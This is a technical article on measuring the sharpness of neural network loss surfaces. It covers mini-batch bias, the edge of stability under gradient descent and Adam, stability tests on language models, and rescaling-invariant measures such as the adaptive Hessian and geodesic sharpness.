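In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) prove that for fixed weights the gap between the average mini-batch λmax and the full-data λmax shrinks as 1/b, where b is the batch size. If the average is 120 at b = 256 and 110 at b = 512, the full-data value should be about 100. This extrapolation requires the top eigenvalue to be well separated from the next one. In the two-example case, the eigenvalues of the average Hessian are tied, and the gap shrinks only as about 1/√b. Drawing 1, 2 or 4 examples with replacement gives a mean λmax of 2, 1.5 and 1.375 respectively.

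Small samples overestimate λmax on average. Averaging the Hessian-vector products over many batches and running the eigenvalue solver on the averaged products reduces this bias, but averaging the eigenvalues from separate batches does not. On average, the estimate can only fall as the sample grows, so a clear drop after doubling the sample means that the original sample was too small.

### Dropout, augmentation, normalization and weight decay

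Dropout randomly switches off signals inside a network during training and scales up the rest to compensate. Suppose that in the two-weight network from earlier, dropout removes the signal between the weights half the time and doubles it otherwise. At (1, 1), the Hessian is [[4, 6], [6, 4]] when the signal is kept, with λmax = 10, and zero when it is dropped. The average Hessian is [[2, 3], [3, 2]], with λmax = 5 and a trace of 4, whereas without dropout λmax and the trace are both 2.

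Data augmentation randomly alters the training inputs, which also changes the loss. If it multiplies the input by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, λmax at (1, 1) becomes 2.12 and the trace 2.08.

Batch normalization uses the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, measured λmax both ways on networks trained to classify CIFAR images:

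| Network and training | λmax, training mode | λmax, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, with weight decay | 40.0 | 21.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, no weight decay | 1.69 | 0.027 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, SGD | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, Gadam | 58.6 | 357 |

Gadam is a variant of the Adam optimizer that averages the weights over the course of training. Switching modes lowered λmax in three rows and raised it sixfold in the fourth, so no fixed factor converts a value measured in one mode into the value for the other. The ratio between the two WideResNets also changes, from 24 in training mode to about 790 in evaluation mode.

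Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero. When it is a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² in the loss, it adds γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. This hardly affects λmax but can make up most of the trace. The WideResNet has 36.5 million weights, so γ = 0.0005 adds 0.0005 to λmax and about 18,300 to the trace. One can subtract these amounts exactly. AdamW applies the decay outside the loss, so the Hessian of the loss contains no such term.

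A stability measurement should keep dropout, augmentation and batch statistics switched on, because training uses the loss computed that way. Finished networks are easier to compare with dropout and augmentation off, normalization in evaluation mode, and no weight penalty in the loss.

### Cross-entropy and confidence

Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes an example by −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With two classes, the network outputs a score z, and if positive scores favour the correct class, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Hessian of the loss ℓ on one example splits into two parts:

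H = ℓ″(z) ∇z∇zᵀ + ℓ′(z) ∇²z,

where ∇z is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which usually dominates, according to Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. For squared loss, ½(z − y)², the factor ℓ″ is always 1. For cross-entropy it is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the network becomes confident.

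A network can become more confident without changing any predicted class. For instance, if the last layer has no bias term, multiplying its weights by 3 triples the score of an example with p = 0.9.

| Quantity | Original | Last layer × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score z | 2.20 | 6.59 |
| Probability p | 0.9 | 0.9986 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.00137 |
| Squared length of ∇z over the earlier weights, relative | 1 | 9 |
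| Gauss-Newton curvature in the earlier weights, relative | 0.09 | 0.0123 |

Tripling the last layer's weights makes the score three times as sensitive to the earlier weights, which would by itself multiply their curvature by 9. But p(1 − p) falls 66-fold, so their curvature falls by a factor of 7.3. The score's sensitivity to the last layer's weights doesn't change, so their curvature falls by a factor of 66.

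For an uncertain example with p = 0.6, the same scaling instead raises the curvature in the earlier weights 6.6-fold, and the break-even point is at p ≈ 0.79. Greater confidence therefore lowers the Hessian of a whole network only when most examples are already classified correctly with some margin. This is normally the case late in training, when gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the last layer. Cohen and colleagues saw λmax drop at the end of training with cross-entropy but not with squared loss. They also tracked the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that doesn't contain the factor p(1 − p) because it is built only from the gradients of the outputs. Its largest eigenvalue kept rising while λmax fell.

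If λmax differs between two classifiers but the kernel's top eigenvalue does not, the difference comes from confidence. A quicker check is to report the training loss and the average of p(1 − p) next to λmax.

Granziol had made a related argument in 2020. For networks with large weights and a low cross-entropy loss, he reasoned, the Hessian is a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks faster than the polynomial grows. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it should raise λmax, even though it usually improves accuracy on new data. He trained five kinds of network with and without it, using γ = 0.0005:

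| Network | Data | Validation accuracy, %, without / with decay | λmax, without / with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 93.48 / 94.08 | 12.26 / 15.84 |
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 94.4 / 96.7 | 14.37 / 17.76 |
| Convolutional, 9 layers | CIFAR-100 | 57.7 / 62.1 | 57.52 / 60.41 |
| PreResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 73.12 / 77.36 | 2.53 / 23.04 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 75.2 / 80.6 | 1.69 / 40.00 |

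Every network was sharper and more accurate with weight decay. The penalty itself adds too little to the Hessian to explain the increase in sharpness. In the logistic regression, the mean eigenvalue rose by 0.0039, and the penalty could account for at most 0.0005 of that. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Gadam reached 75.8% accuracy with λmax = 388, and SGD reached 73.5% with λmax = 10.

Granziol concluded that researchers should abandon the trace and λmax when they discuss generalization. His results show that ranking networks by λmax can go wrong when their weight decay differs. But weight decay also changes how confident a network becomes, so the results don't show whether the ranking also fails for networks with the same training loss.

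Later work by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), also offers an explanation for the Gadam result. They found that optimizers like Adam can train in regions too sharp for ordinary gradient descent, and they mention Granziol's VGG as an example. When they stopped a set of Wide ResNets at the same training loss of 0.1, the runs with higher learning rates ended flatter and generalized better, the opposite of Granziol's pattern.

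### The learning-rate limit and progressive sharpening

The learning rate η affects λmax through the stability limit from the first section. On a quadratic loss, a gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so for a given learning rate the weights stay bounded only if

λmax ≤ 2/η.

With momentum, each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one, and the distance follows x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)x(t) − βx(t−1). At the limit, x alternates between 1 and −1. Substituting these values gives −1 = 1 + β − ηλ + β, so the limit on λ rises to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9.

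In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that λmax usually doesn't stay well below the limit of 2/η in a successful run. They trained networks by gradient descent on all the training data at once and measured λmax during training. As long as λmax was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, a pattern they called progressive sharpening. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

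To keep λmax below the limit throughout that run, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. The limit at that rate is 12.5, about 1/180 of the peak λmax in the slow run.

Progressive sharpening was slight for wide or shallow networks and for easy datasets. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that it happens only if λmax starts below the level at which it would settle and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

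### The edge of stability

When λmax reaches 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic model predicts. In one run by Cohen and colleagues with η = 0.01, λmax reached 200, the oscillations grew, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss still kept falling over longer periods, with many short-lived increases, and training didn't diverge. Meanwhile, λmax hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

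They also showed that the learning rate was limiting λmax. In another run at the edge of stability, they cut the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300. λmax began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training survives. The quadratic model treats the curvature as fixed, but it changes with the weights, and this change appears in the cubic term of the loss. If the weights swing a distance x to either side of the valley along the top eigenvector, the slopes on the two sides cancel to first order. What remains on average is an extra gradient of about

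½x²∇λmax.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the oscillation pushes the weights toward lower λmax. This push strengthens as the oscillation grows, until λmax drops below the limit and the oscillation dies down.

The two-weight network shows the effect. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², and λmax at a minimum is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so any moderate swing across the valley lowers the λmax of the minimum below the weights. In one run, training starts at (2, 0.51) with η = 0.6. The nearby minimum at (2, ½) has a λmax of 4.25, which is above the stability limit 2/η of 3.33. The loss climbs from 0.0002 to 0.31 in nine steps and then falls sharply. The weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where λmax is about 2.5.

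They stay there because nothing along this valley raises λmax again. In larger networks, progressive sharpening raises it, and the two effects balance near 2/η.

### Mini-batches

With mini-batches, the full-data λmax typically settles below 2/η, and lower still when the batches are small. Andreyev and Beneventano identified a different quantity that settles at the limit, which they call batch sharpness:

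E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian on a batch B and E is the average over batches. It is the average curvature that each step meets on its own batch. In their CIFAR-10 experiments it settled near 2/η at every batch size they tested.

To check which quantity limits training, the study changed the settings in the middle of a run. Raising the learning rate caused a spike in the loss, although the full-data λmax was below both the old limit and the new one. Lowering the learning rate let λmax rise again, but to a lower level than in a run that had used the lower rate from the start. λmax depends on the history of the run as well as its current settings, and the study found no simple formula for its final value. The experiments covered only image classifiers trained with SGD without momentum.

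*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the self-stabilization argument to SGD. Gradient noise strengthens the effect that lowers λmax, so λmax stabilizes below 2/η.

Small batches raise the reported λmax when used for measurement but lower the true λmax when used for training. A paper that measures λmax at its training batch size mixes these two effects, which is another reason to measure on a large fixed sample.

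### Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's recent gradient size. The relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors. Adam's momentum is an average that gives the newest gradient a weight of 1 − β₁, which has the same effect as multiplying η by 1 − β₁. The momentum limit then becomes

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η),

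or 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. In full-batch training, Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian settled at this level, while the ordinary λmax usually kept rising.

Over 200 steps of training with Adam, the weights oscillated and the gradients grew when the preconditioned λmax crossed the stability limit. Adam then increased its divisors, which lowered the preconditioned λmax without moving the weights to a flatter region. At a higher learning rate, the weights did move to a flatter region. For a given training speed, Adam ended at a much higher ordinary λmax than gradient descent with momentum, so differences in ordinary λmax between networks trained with different optimizers largely reflect the choice of optimizer.

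| Training method | Quantity that settles | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, all data | λmax | 2/η |
| The same with momentum 0.9 | λmax | 3.8/η |
| SGD, mini-batches, no momentum | Batch sharpness | 2/η |
| Adam, all data, β₁ = 0.9 | Preconditioned λmax | 38/η |

Weight decay of strength γ changes 2/η to 2/η − γ in these limits, as Kalra and colleagues derive for gradient descent and Adam. The change is usually negligible. For example, with η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, it lowers 2,000 to 1,999.9.

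### Tests on language models

Language models train with mini-batches and adaptive optimizers, so none of the simple formulas applies exactly. In 2026, two groups tested stability directly. They replaced the loss around a saved checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, continued training on it with altered settings, and recorded when training diverged.

Cai and colleagues varied the learning rate at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Before the learning rate decayed, it was often close to the limit, the smallest rate that made the quadratic model diverge, so training was at the edge of stability. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and didn't return. Very high learning rates took training past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse. The edge disappeared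 with small batches.

Meterez and colleagues dispute the result for small batches. They varied the learning rate and batch size together, by factors from ¼ to 4, on their 150-million-weight model. With batches of 1 or 64 sequences, stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which suggests that noise causes the instability. With batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered, as in full-batch training. Halving the learning rate made the quadratic model stable in every case, so training was never more than a factor of 2 past the edge of stability.

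Meterez and colleagues suggest that Cai and colleagues' simulations, which lasted at most 50 steps (13 million tokens for batches of 256 sequences), were too short. Their own ran for up to 300 million tokens. This explanation is plausible, since instability from noise can take many steps to appear. But their evidence comes from one model size, and they removed the most extreme 1% of sequences because otherwise nearly every setting diverged.

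The edge of stability also appears with Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a generalized form of sharpness levels off in models with 22 million to 1 billion weights.

### Using a value measured at the edge

At the edge of stability, λmax mostly reflects the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent leads to a λmax of about 200 with η = 0.01 and about 100 with η = 0.02, whether or not the two networks differ in any other way. If the network trained at the higher learning rate is also more accurate, this comparison doesn't show whether the lower λmax or the higher learning rate improved the accuracy.

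A useful number to report is therefore λmax divided by the stability limit for the optimizer in use. For plain gradient descent, this ratio is ηλmax/2. If the ratio is close to 1, the learning rate largely explains the measured λmax. If it is far below 1, the run may never have reached the edge of stability, small batches may be holding λmax down, the learning rate may have decayed recently, or confident predictions may have shrunk the Hessian.

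Most published networks finish training with a falling learning rate, and this decay affects the measured λmax. Kalra and colleagues observed that the preconditioned λmax of a GPT-style model fell during warmup, stayed level while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during the decay. The λmax of a finished network therefore depends on how far and how fast the learning rate fell. For a fair comparison, the runs should have the same optimizer, batch size and entire learning-rate schedule, and similar training losses.

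The learning rate constrains the trace less tightly than the top eigenvalue. The limit of 2/η applies to each eigenvalue separately, and Cohen and colleagues saw the next few eigenvalues level off near it as well. If k eigenvalues are at the limit, they contribute 2k/η to the trace, but the learning rate determines neither k nor the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

The close link between λmax and the learning rate is an advantage when diagnosing instability. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found in a one-dimensional test that the loss spiked when the preconditioned λmax exceeded its limit. An engineer who sees spikes in a larger run can check whether the preconditioned λmax exceeds its limit just before them. If it does, a lower learning rate or a longer warmup is a reasonable first remedy. If it stays well below the limit, the cause is more likely to be something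 else, such as bad data.

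## Comparing networks whose weights are scaled differently

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in λmax and the trace. The two-weight network multiplies its input by ab, so it computes the same function at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). At a minimum of the loss, both measures equal a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The two settings have the same loss on unseen data, so the fiftyfold difference in sharpness does not reflect any difference in generalization.

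### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues turned this observation into a general objection to using sharpness to predict generalization. They studied networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies its output by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change.

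Convolutional layers and leaky ReLUs allow the same rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version for any activation whose output scales by cᵖ when its input scales by c. For a squared ReLU, p is 2, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c requires dividing its outgoing weights by c².

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two neighbouring ReLU layers. Since L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂), differentiating twice gives the Hessian at the rescaled weights:

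H′ = DHD, with D = diag(α⁻¹, α).

Here α⁻¹ appears once for each weight in the first layer, and α once for each weight in the next. A weight that is 10 times larger must change by 10 times as much to have the same effect, so the slope along it is 10 times smaller and the curvature 100 times smaller. For the two-weight network, α = 10 changes the Hessian from [[1, 1], [1, 1]] to [[0.01, 1], [1, 100]].

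Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into one that computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large trace and λmax. At such a minimum, at least one diagonal entry γ of the Hessian is positive. Rescaling multiplies the first layer's weights by α and divides the next layer's by α. If γ belongs to the first layer, it becomes γ/α², which grows without bound as α approaches zero. If it belongs to the next layer, it becomes γα², which grows without bound as α increases. λmax is at least as large as every diagonal entry, and at a minimum the trace is at least as large as λmax, so both measures grow without bound too.

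In deeper networks, rescaling can raise most of the nonzero eigenvalues at once. Dinh and colleagues divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by β and multiply those of the smallest by β^(K−1), where K is the number of layers. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can grow without limit as β increases. For example, if the rank is 100,000 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, at least 99,000 eigenvalues can grow this way.

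Direct measurements of the loss have the same problem. At (10, 0.1), moving the weights a distance of 0.1 can set the second weight to zero and raise the loss to 0.5, while at (1, 1) the same distance raises the loss by at most 0.0107. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the volume of the low-loss region, but this volume can be infinite. In the two-weight network, the region follows the hyperbola ab = 1 forever and narrows only in proportion to 1/a, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no all-zero layer, so it cannot rank these minima. They found no similar counterexample for Keskar and colleagues' search in random subspaces.

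The objection applies to generalization, but the ordinary Hessian is still the right matrix for measuring stability and noise tolerance. At (10, 0.1), gradient descent needs a learning rate below about 0.02 instead of 1, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.50 on average instead of 0.01.

### Layers followed by normalization

A normalization layer divides its inputs by their spread, so multiplying only the weights v of the layer just before it by a positive number c leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring that constant, the loss satisfies L(cv) = L(v), so multiplying v by c divides the gradient with respect to v by c and the Hessian by c².

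Only the direction of v affects the loss in such a layer. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 10 by 0.57 degrees. Making the vector ten times longer therefore divides the curvature by 100.

This scaling can lower the curvature without limit as well as raise it. Dinh and colleagues describe this for weight normalization, which replaces a weight vector w with s·v/‖v‖ and trains s and v separately. With respect to v, every minimum is equivalent to one that is infinitely sharp and to one that is infinitely flat. In a whole network, however, λmax cannot fall below the largest curvature in the layers that keep their scale.

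Weight decay shrinks the weights of normalized layers, which raises the loss's curvature in those layers. This may partly explain why Granziol's WideResNet had a λmax about 24 times as high with weight decay as without it. Shrinking the normalized weights to a fifth of their norm would by itself raise the curvature in those layers by a factor of 25.

### Whether training produces such rescalings

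Dinh and colleagues proved that very sharp equivalent networks exist, but not that training finds them. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference a² − b² nearly constant. Training from small weights therefore ends near the balanced minimum (1, 1), while training from unbalanced weights ends at an unbalanced minimum.

*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) extends this to networks with many layers and no activation functions. It assumes a regression problem with more examples than input dimensions, and training in very small steps from small weights. All the layers then end with nearly equal norms, and the final λmax is at most 4Λ/λ times the lowest λmax of any minimum, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix.

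In experiments, the final λmax rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the stability limit, 2/η. In this setting the network computes the same function at every minimum, so ordinary training can produce networks with identical outputs and very different λmax.

Weight decay counteracts the imbalance, but it can be slow. In the two-weight network, decay of strength γ shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about 2γη per step. With γ = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, halving this difference takes about 69,000 steps, or 177 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. At η = 0.1 it takes a tenth as long, and the stability limit of 20 on λmax already rules out a minimum like (10, 0.1). A high learning rate therefore guards against extreme rescaling better than weight decay does. At η = 0.01, equivalent minima can still have any λmax from 2 to 200.

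Results by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that weight scales are comparable within one training recipe but not across architectures. They tried to explain the generalization gap with a measure of sharpness and a measure of the network's size. For WideResNets trained by SGD on CIFAR-100, a linear fit explained 95% of the variation in the gap when they measured size by the length of the weight vector, even though rescaling changes that length. The fit explained 92% when they measured size from the network's outputs.

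They then pooled four architectures and looked at pairs in which one network was both less sharp and smaller. That network had the larger generalization gap in 28% of pairs when size was measured by the length of the weight vector, and in 1.7% when it was measured from the outputs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay balances the weights, though these correlations don't test that directly.

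Another reply to Dinh and colleagues is that rescaling cannot make a fixed function arbitrarily flat, at least without normalization layers. In the two-weight network, a² + b² is never below 2ab, which is 2 at a minimum with positive weights. For a linear network with L layers that computes the best linear predictor w*, Marion and Chizat prove that

λmax ≥ 2La‖w*‖^(2−2/L),

where a is the average squared size of the inputs along the direction of w*. Their loss has no factor of ½, so the bound is 4 for the two-weight network, or 2 with the loss used here. The minimum at (1, 1) reaches it exactly.

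Without normalization layers, a low λmax is more informative than a high one, because rescaling alone can produce a high one. The lower limit on λmax also grows with depth. For example, if a network multiplies its input by L weights that all equal 1, every entry of the Hessian is 1, and λmax is L.

*Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses this lower limit as the measure, taking the smallest sharpness that any rescaling of the layers can reach. For the trace, it has a simple form. Let T₁ to T_L be the sums of the Hessian's diagonal entries in each layer. Rescaling layer k by αₖ turns Tₖ into Tₖ/αₖ², and the product of all the αₖ must be 1. The sum is lowest when all its terms are equal, which gives

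minimum trace = L(T₁T₂…T_L)^(1/L).

For the two-weight network, the measure equals 2√(b²a²) = 2 at every minimum. *Minimum sharpness* reports that it correlates with the generalization gap about as well as earlier invariant measures do.

### The adaptive Hessian

A more common correction is to measure each disturbance relative to the size of the weight it changes. *ASAM* (2021) introduced this as adaptive sharpness, in which a larger weight may move farther. The corresponding matrix, in the form that Cheng and colleagues use, is the adaptive Hessian:

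diag(|w|) H diag(|w|).

The adaptive Hessian's entry in row i and column j is |wᵢ||wⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. If rescaling multiplies wᵢ by cᵢ and wⱼ by cⱼ, it divides Hᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼ, so the entry stays the same. At every minimum of the two-weight network's loss where both weights are positive, the adaptive Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so its trace and λmax are both 2.

The methods for estimating the trace and top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian also work for the adaptive Hessian. To multiply the adaptive Hessian by a vector, one multiplies each entry of the vector by the absolute value of the matching weight, computes the ordinary Hessian-vector product, and scales the entries of the result in the same way. The two scaling steps add almost no compute.

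Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the invariance of adaptive sharpness for residual networks. Rescaling a convolutional layer that is followed by batch normalization does not change adaptive sharpness. Neither does multiplying the trainable scale and shift of a batch normalization layer by α and dividing the next convolution by α.

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that the adaptive Hessian still changes with the scale of the final classifier, and so with the network's confidence. It also changes with depth, since the chain of L weights has an adaptive trace of L even though its function is the same for every L. A weight that is exactly zero contributes nothing to the adaptive Hessian, however steep the loss is along that weight.

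### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived an invariant measure from the features inside a network. They choose one layer with weight matrix w and treat its inputs φ(x) as the features. Disturbing the features by a matrix A has the same effect as disturbing the weights by wA, because

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ.

Robustness to small changes in the features is therefore a kind of flatness in the weights. Averaging the rise in loss over random rotations of size δ gives about δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features and κ is the relative flatness:

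κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ tr(Hₛ,ₛ′), summed over all pairs of rows s and s′.

Here wₛ is a row of w, ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ is the dot product of two rows, and Hₛ,ₛ′ is the part of the Hessian that links them. Despite its name, κ is larger when the minimum is sharper. In the two-weight network, if the chosen layer is the second weight, b, the Hessian entry is a², so κ = b²a² = 1 at every minimum.

Rescaling whole layers leaves κ unchanged. Rescaling individual neurons does too, unless those neurons produce the chosen features. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each feature by what they call its variance over the training sample. The argument works only if the divisor is the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the feature.

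### Measures based on the Fisher matrix

The Fisher information matrix F describes how fast a network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. For a small weight change dθ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how much they differ, is about ½dθᵀF dθ. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The Fisher-Rao norm is θᵀFθ, where θ is the vector of all the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling changes θ and F in opposite ways, so the norm stays the same. For the two-weight network with squared loss, it equals (2ab)², which is 4 at every minimum.

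Two ReLU networks with no bias terms, the same depth and the same scores on the training data have the same Fisher-Rao norm, even if their weights differ and they behave differently on other inputs. In such a network with L layers, multiplying every weight by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)^L, so the derivative of the output along θ is L times the output. Substituting this into θᵀFθ gives L² times the variance of the network's class scores under its own predicted probabilities, averaged over the training examples.

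Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, instead use the inverse of F to measure the gradients:

IGS = (1/N) Σ gᵢᵀF†gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and F† is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts F only along directions where it is nonzero. IGS stands for information geometric sharpness. It stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the predictions, including nonlinear ones, which change all the measures described so far.

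IGS resembles Takeuchi's information criterion, a classical estimate of the generalization gap for large samples. The criterion uses the inverse of the Hessian in place of F† and averages over the true data distribution. IGS contains no second derivatives of the loss. For the two-weight network with squared loss, it reduces to the squared error (ab − 1)², which is zero at every minimum. IGS is also hard to compute for large networks, because F has as many entries as the Hessian.

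### Attention layers

Attention weights can be changed in more ways than rescaling without affecting the network's output. To compare two tokens with feature vectors x and y, an attention head computes xᵀGKᵀy, where G and K are its query and key matrices, each with h columns. For any invertible h × h matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ leaves the product GKᵀ unchanged, so the result stays the same. A diagonal A rescales the columns of G and K, and other choices mix them.

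da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that this freedom makes half of a layer's weights redundant. A layer with one head and four d × d matrices has 4d² weights. The query and key matrices allow d² independent changes that don't affect the output, and the value and output matrices allow another d².

The adaptive Hessian does not correct for mixing. Suppose G and K each have a single row with two entries, the output is g₁k₁ + g₂k₂, and the loss is half the squared distance of the output from 1. The table shows three settings with the same output.

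| G | K | Output | Ordinary trace | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (11, −10) | 1 | 223 | 442 |

The rotation from the first row to the second halves the adaptive trace but doesn't change the ordinary trace. Both traces are over 100 times as large in the last row as in the first. All three Hessians have rank 1, so each one's λmax equals its trace.

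Da Silva and colleagues remove the redundancy by treating all equivalent weight settings as a single point in a new space. A disturbance that only moves between equivalent settings has no effect there, so they exclude it. They then change how to measure the length of a disturbance. One of their two definitions of squared length is

tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹ΔGᵀΔG] + tr[(KᵀK)⁻¹ΔKᵀΔK],

where ΔG and ΔK are the changes to the two matrices. This value doesn't depend on A. The inverses exist only if the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, so they add a small constant to the diagonals; the results did not depend on it as long as it was small enough.

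The disturbance also follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in the new space. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss at the end of any geodesic of length ρ. For the two-weight network, the squared length is (Δa/a)² + (Δb/b)², and the geodesics multiply both weights by the same factor. A geodesic of length ρ = 0.1 multiplies each weight by at most e^(0.0707), so the loss rises by 0.0115 at every minimum. With the other definition of length, which scales the change in each weight by the size of the other weight, the rise is 0.0100. Both definitions are invariant under the symmetry, and da Silva and colleagues compare choosing between them to choosing a preconditioner.

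Geodesics rarely have an exact formula, so for attention layers da Silva and colleagues approximate them by adding a second-order correction to a straight step. The method needs only gradients, not Hessians. Without the correction, it reduces to existing forms of adaptive sharpness. They report that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalization in transformers.

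They tested the measure on large vision transformers and language models using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They report a stronger correlation than any they knew of from earlier work. A value near −1 also counts as strong, so ranking models this way requires knowing the sign for that type of model.

They also calculated geodesic sharpness for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by its own pair of weights and add up the results. With uncorrelated inputs of equal size and the second definition of length, geodesic sharpness is proportional to the distance between the learned predictor and the least-squares solution. It is therefore the same for every network that reaches the exact minimum, and differs among the others only according to how far their predictors are from that solution.

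### Before comparing two networks

When the purpose is to compare generalization, the following steps show whether rescaling could explain a difference in sharpness.

1. List the changes to the weights that don't affect the output. Look for neighbouring ReLU layers, layers that feed directly into normalization, and attention layers.
2. Compare the norm of each layer's weights between the two networks. If the architecture and training recipe are the same and the norms agree within a few percent, simple layer rescaling can explain only a small difference in sharpness. A 5% difference in one layer's norm changes the curvature in that layer by about 10%.
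3. Test the code. Multiply one ReLU layer, including its biases, by 2, divide the next layer's weights by 2, and confirm that the outputs match. The ordinary trace should change and the adaptive trace should not.
4. Compute the adaptive trace and adaptive λmax next to the ordinary ones. Hutchinson's probes can also give the trace of each layer at no extra cost, because one can add up the products of z and Hz separately for each layer. The minimum trace then follows from the formula above.
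5. For transformers, repeat the calculation after applying a few random rotations to the query and key matrices of each head. If the adaptive value changes by as much as the difference between the networks, it cannot support a ranking. This test assumes that the head has no bias terms, position-dependent rotations or normalization between the two matrices.

If the ordinary and adaptive measures rank the networks in opposite orders, the ordinary ranking may reflect the scale of the weights. This is less likely if the rankings agree, but differences in the networks' confidence can still affect both measures. Networks of different depths are hard to compare by either measure, because both grow with depth even when the function the network computes stays the same.

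### Why invariance is not enough

An invariant measure gives equivalent networks the same value, but it may not distinguish networks that generalize well from those that don't. For example, the training loss is invariant to every change that preserves the outputs, yet it can be near zero for networks with very different generalization gaps. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a measure based on the whole Hessian spectrum, also treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient.

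Jang and colleagues compared five measures with the generalization gap. One of the measures, by Rangamani and colleagues, also treats equivalent networks as a single point, but corrects only for rescaling.

| Measure | Invariant to layer rescaling | Correlation, MNIST | Correlation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGS | Yes | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Ordinary Hessian trace | No | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Relative flatness | Yes | 0.570 | 0.555 |
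| Rangamani and colleagues' measure | Yes | 0.565 | 0.538 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | Yes | 0.366 | 0.233 |

The ordinary trace did better than three of the four invariant measures on MNIST and two of the four on CIFAR-10. Rescaling was probably not the main source of error among these networks.

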